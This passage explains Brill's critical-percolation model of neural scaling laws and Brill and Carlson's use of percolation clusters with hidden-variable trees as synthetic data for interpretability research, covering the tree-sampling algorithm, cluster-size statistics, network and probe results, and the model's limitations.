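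In that setting, Brill simulated 316 clusters per data set, with 300 to 30 million sites each, and let the target value drift randomly from each site to its neighbours. Nearest-neighbour regression followed the predicted curves for model size and data over 50 random seeds. The setup helped the regression a lot, because Brill gave it each point's cluster and the exact path lengths between points, and fitted a separate efficiency factor for each cluster.

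The comparison with language models is looser. A reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments, an influential set of scaling measurements, gave exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The predicted exponent for data is 0.5, which would mean that more efficient learning is possible. The predicted exponent for parameters is 1 if each parameter counts as one adjustable piece, but 0.39 if the number of pieces grows only with the network's width. Brill leaves open which is right.

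The model also has no mechanism that pushes real data towards the critical point. Brill argues instead that people choose data sets worth learning. Far below p_c, a learner can do little but memorise, and far above it, the function depends on too many dimensions to learn efficiently.

Brill later mentored a project that placed a single critical cluster in an ordinary vector space and trained neural networks on it. The error of nearest-neighbour regression again fell about as predicted, with a slope of −0.49 on logarithmic axes against a predicted −0.5. The theory predicted a slope of −1 for ReLU networks, but two attempts gave about −0.7 and −0.5, even after extensive tuning. Target functions that varied more strongly brought the slope close to −1, though only over short ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 training points. These results leave the theory's main prediction for neural networks unconfirmed,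 but they don't refute it, because the labels may have been too simple or the training not good enough.

### Adding a tree of hidden variables

In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) gave the clusters known hidden variables so that they could be used to test interpretability. They start with the points of one cluster and add the connections between them one at a time, in random order. Each connection joins two groups of points and creates a hidden variable that belongs to all the points in both groups. This variable becomes the parent of the two groups' previous top variables. When the cluster is complete, its hidden variables form a binary tree, with the single points at the bottom.

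Simulating a grid in 100 dimensions is out of the question, but it is also unnecessary. A critical cluster of n points has the same shape, statistically, as a tree drawn at random from all the possible trees on n labelled points. Brill and Carlson's algorithm draws such a tree and its hidden variables together:

1. Arrange the points in a random circle, each as its own group.
2. Pick any point at random, and find the next group around the circle from the point's own.
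3. Pick a random point in that next group, connect the two points, and merge the groups under a new hidden variable.
4. Repeat until one group is left.

Here is a run on five points, which stand in the order A, B, C, D, E around the circle.

| Merge | First point | Next group | New connection | Points under the new variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | B–C | B, C |
| 2 | E | A | E–A | A, E |
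| 3 | C | D | C–D | B, C, D |
| 4 | C | A, E | C–A | all five |

Merging only groups that are next to each other on the circle gives the right probabilities. When connections appear in random order in a random tree, two groups of sizes n_i and n_j merge next with probability (n_i + n_j)/(n(k − 1)), where k is the number of groups left. The algorithm gives the same probability because the first point falls in one of these two groups with probability (n_i + n_j)/n, and the other group is next on the circle with probability 1/(k − 1). After the first merge above, for example, B and C next merge with D with probability 3/15, while A and E merge with each other with probability 2/15. Brill and Carlson also generated 500,000 trees on six points and found that all 1,296 possible trees came up about equally often. The algorithm's running time is almost proportional to n.

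Each hidden variable then receives a random value z from the standard normal distribution. The target for a point x is the sum of the values on its path from the top of the tree down to the point itself, scaled to keep the variance at 1:

y = (z₀ + z₁ + … + z_d)/√(1 + d),

where d is the depth of the point. In the example, B's path contains the variable for all five points, the one for B, C and D, the one for B and C, and B's own, so its target is the sum of four values divided by 2. B and C share three of their four values, and their targets have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation is 0.58 for B and D and 0.29 for B and E.

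### Why one new cluster for every three points

A full data set needs many clusters with the right distribution of sizes. Brill and Carlson add points one at a time. Each new point starts a cluster with probability g and otherwise joins an existing cluster, chosen with probability proportional to its size. Let n_s be the number of clusters of size s, divided by the total number of points. Clusters reach size s when a cluster of size s − 1 gains a point, and leave it when they gain another. Once the proportions have settled,

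n_s = (1 − g)[(s − 1)n_{s−1} − s n_s],

which rearranges to

n_s/n_{s−1} = (s − 1)/(s + 1/(1 − g)).

For large s, this ratio is about 1 − [1 + 1/(1 − g)]/s, as it is for a power law with exponent 1 + 1/(1 − g). When g = 1/3, the exponent is 5/2, the same as for critical percolation.

It also follows that the average cluster has only three points. For their experiments, Brill and Carlson generated 2 million points and then dropped every cluster with fewer than 500. By the formula above, clusters of 500 or more hold about 6% of the points, so roughly 120,000 remained.

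### What a network learns from the clusters

Brill and Carlson also gave each point a position in 100 dimensions. They placed one point of a cluster, then put each neighbour a random step away. They trained networks with three residual blocks to predict the target from the position, both on a data set with a single cluster of 200,000 points and on the filtered data set, which has many clusters. The table gives R², the share of the target's variance that each method explained.

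| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The nearest-neighbour method could use the full data set, and Brill and Carlson treat its result as an estimate of the best achievable. Its success means that the score is not evidence that the network learned a hierarchy, because copying the target of a nearby point would do just as well.

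They therefore trained linear probes to read the value of each hidden variable from the network's activity. The probes had consistently lower errors on this activity than on the raw input, so the network had made the hidden variables easier to read. The advantage was smallest for variables that cover large parts of a cluster, perhaps because the positions of the points already reveal them. Each variable is a weak signal, since a typical point in a cluster of 200,000 lies under about 560 of them and each contributes only a small fraction of the point's target.

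The probes' errors were much the same in all three blocks, both for single variables and for running sums down the tree. They gave no sign that early layers represent the broad groups and later layers add finer ones. Deeper networks might behave differently, since three blocks leave little room for such a progression. These results, like those from Allen-Zhu and Li's probes, do not establish that the network uses the hidden variables.

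### Kinds and parts

The percolation tree sorts whole inputs into classes and subclasses, whereas the random hierarchy model's grammar divides a single input into parts.

| | Class and subclass | Whole and part |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a retriever is a dog | a dog has a head |
| A node of the tree covers | a set of data points | a piece of one input |
| Data models | percolation, SynthSAEBench | random grammars |

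Real concepts involve both subclasses and parts. A tool that recovers the subclasses in percolation data might still fail to find the phrases in a sentence, and vice versa. The percolation tree gives each point a single line of ancestors, so it can't represent something that belongs to two overlapping classes, such as a penguin, which is both a bird and a swimmer. Brill and Carlson suggest that clusters above the critical point, which can contain loops, might represent overlapping concepts.

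Other gaps are more practical. The inputs are vectors and the targets are single numbers, so the model does not yet cover text or classification. The model also assumes that the grid is occupied at random, and nobody has directly tested whether this assumption holds for real data. The model was built for interpretability research, but Brill and Carlson have tried only linear probes on it. In language models, a larger SAE often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones. Brill and Carlson propose checking whether the same happens in networks trained on percolation data, where the correct way to split each group is known.
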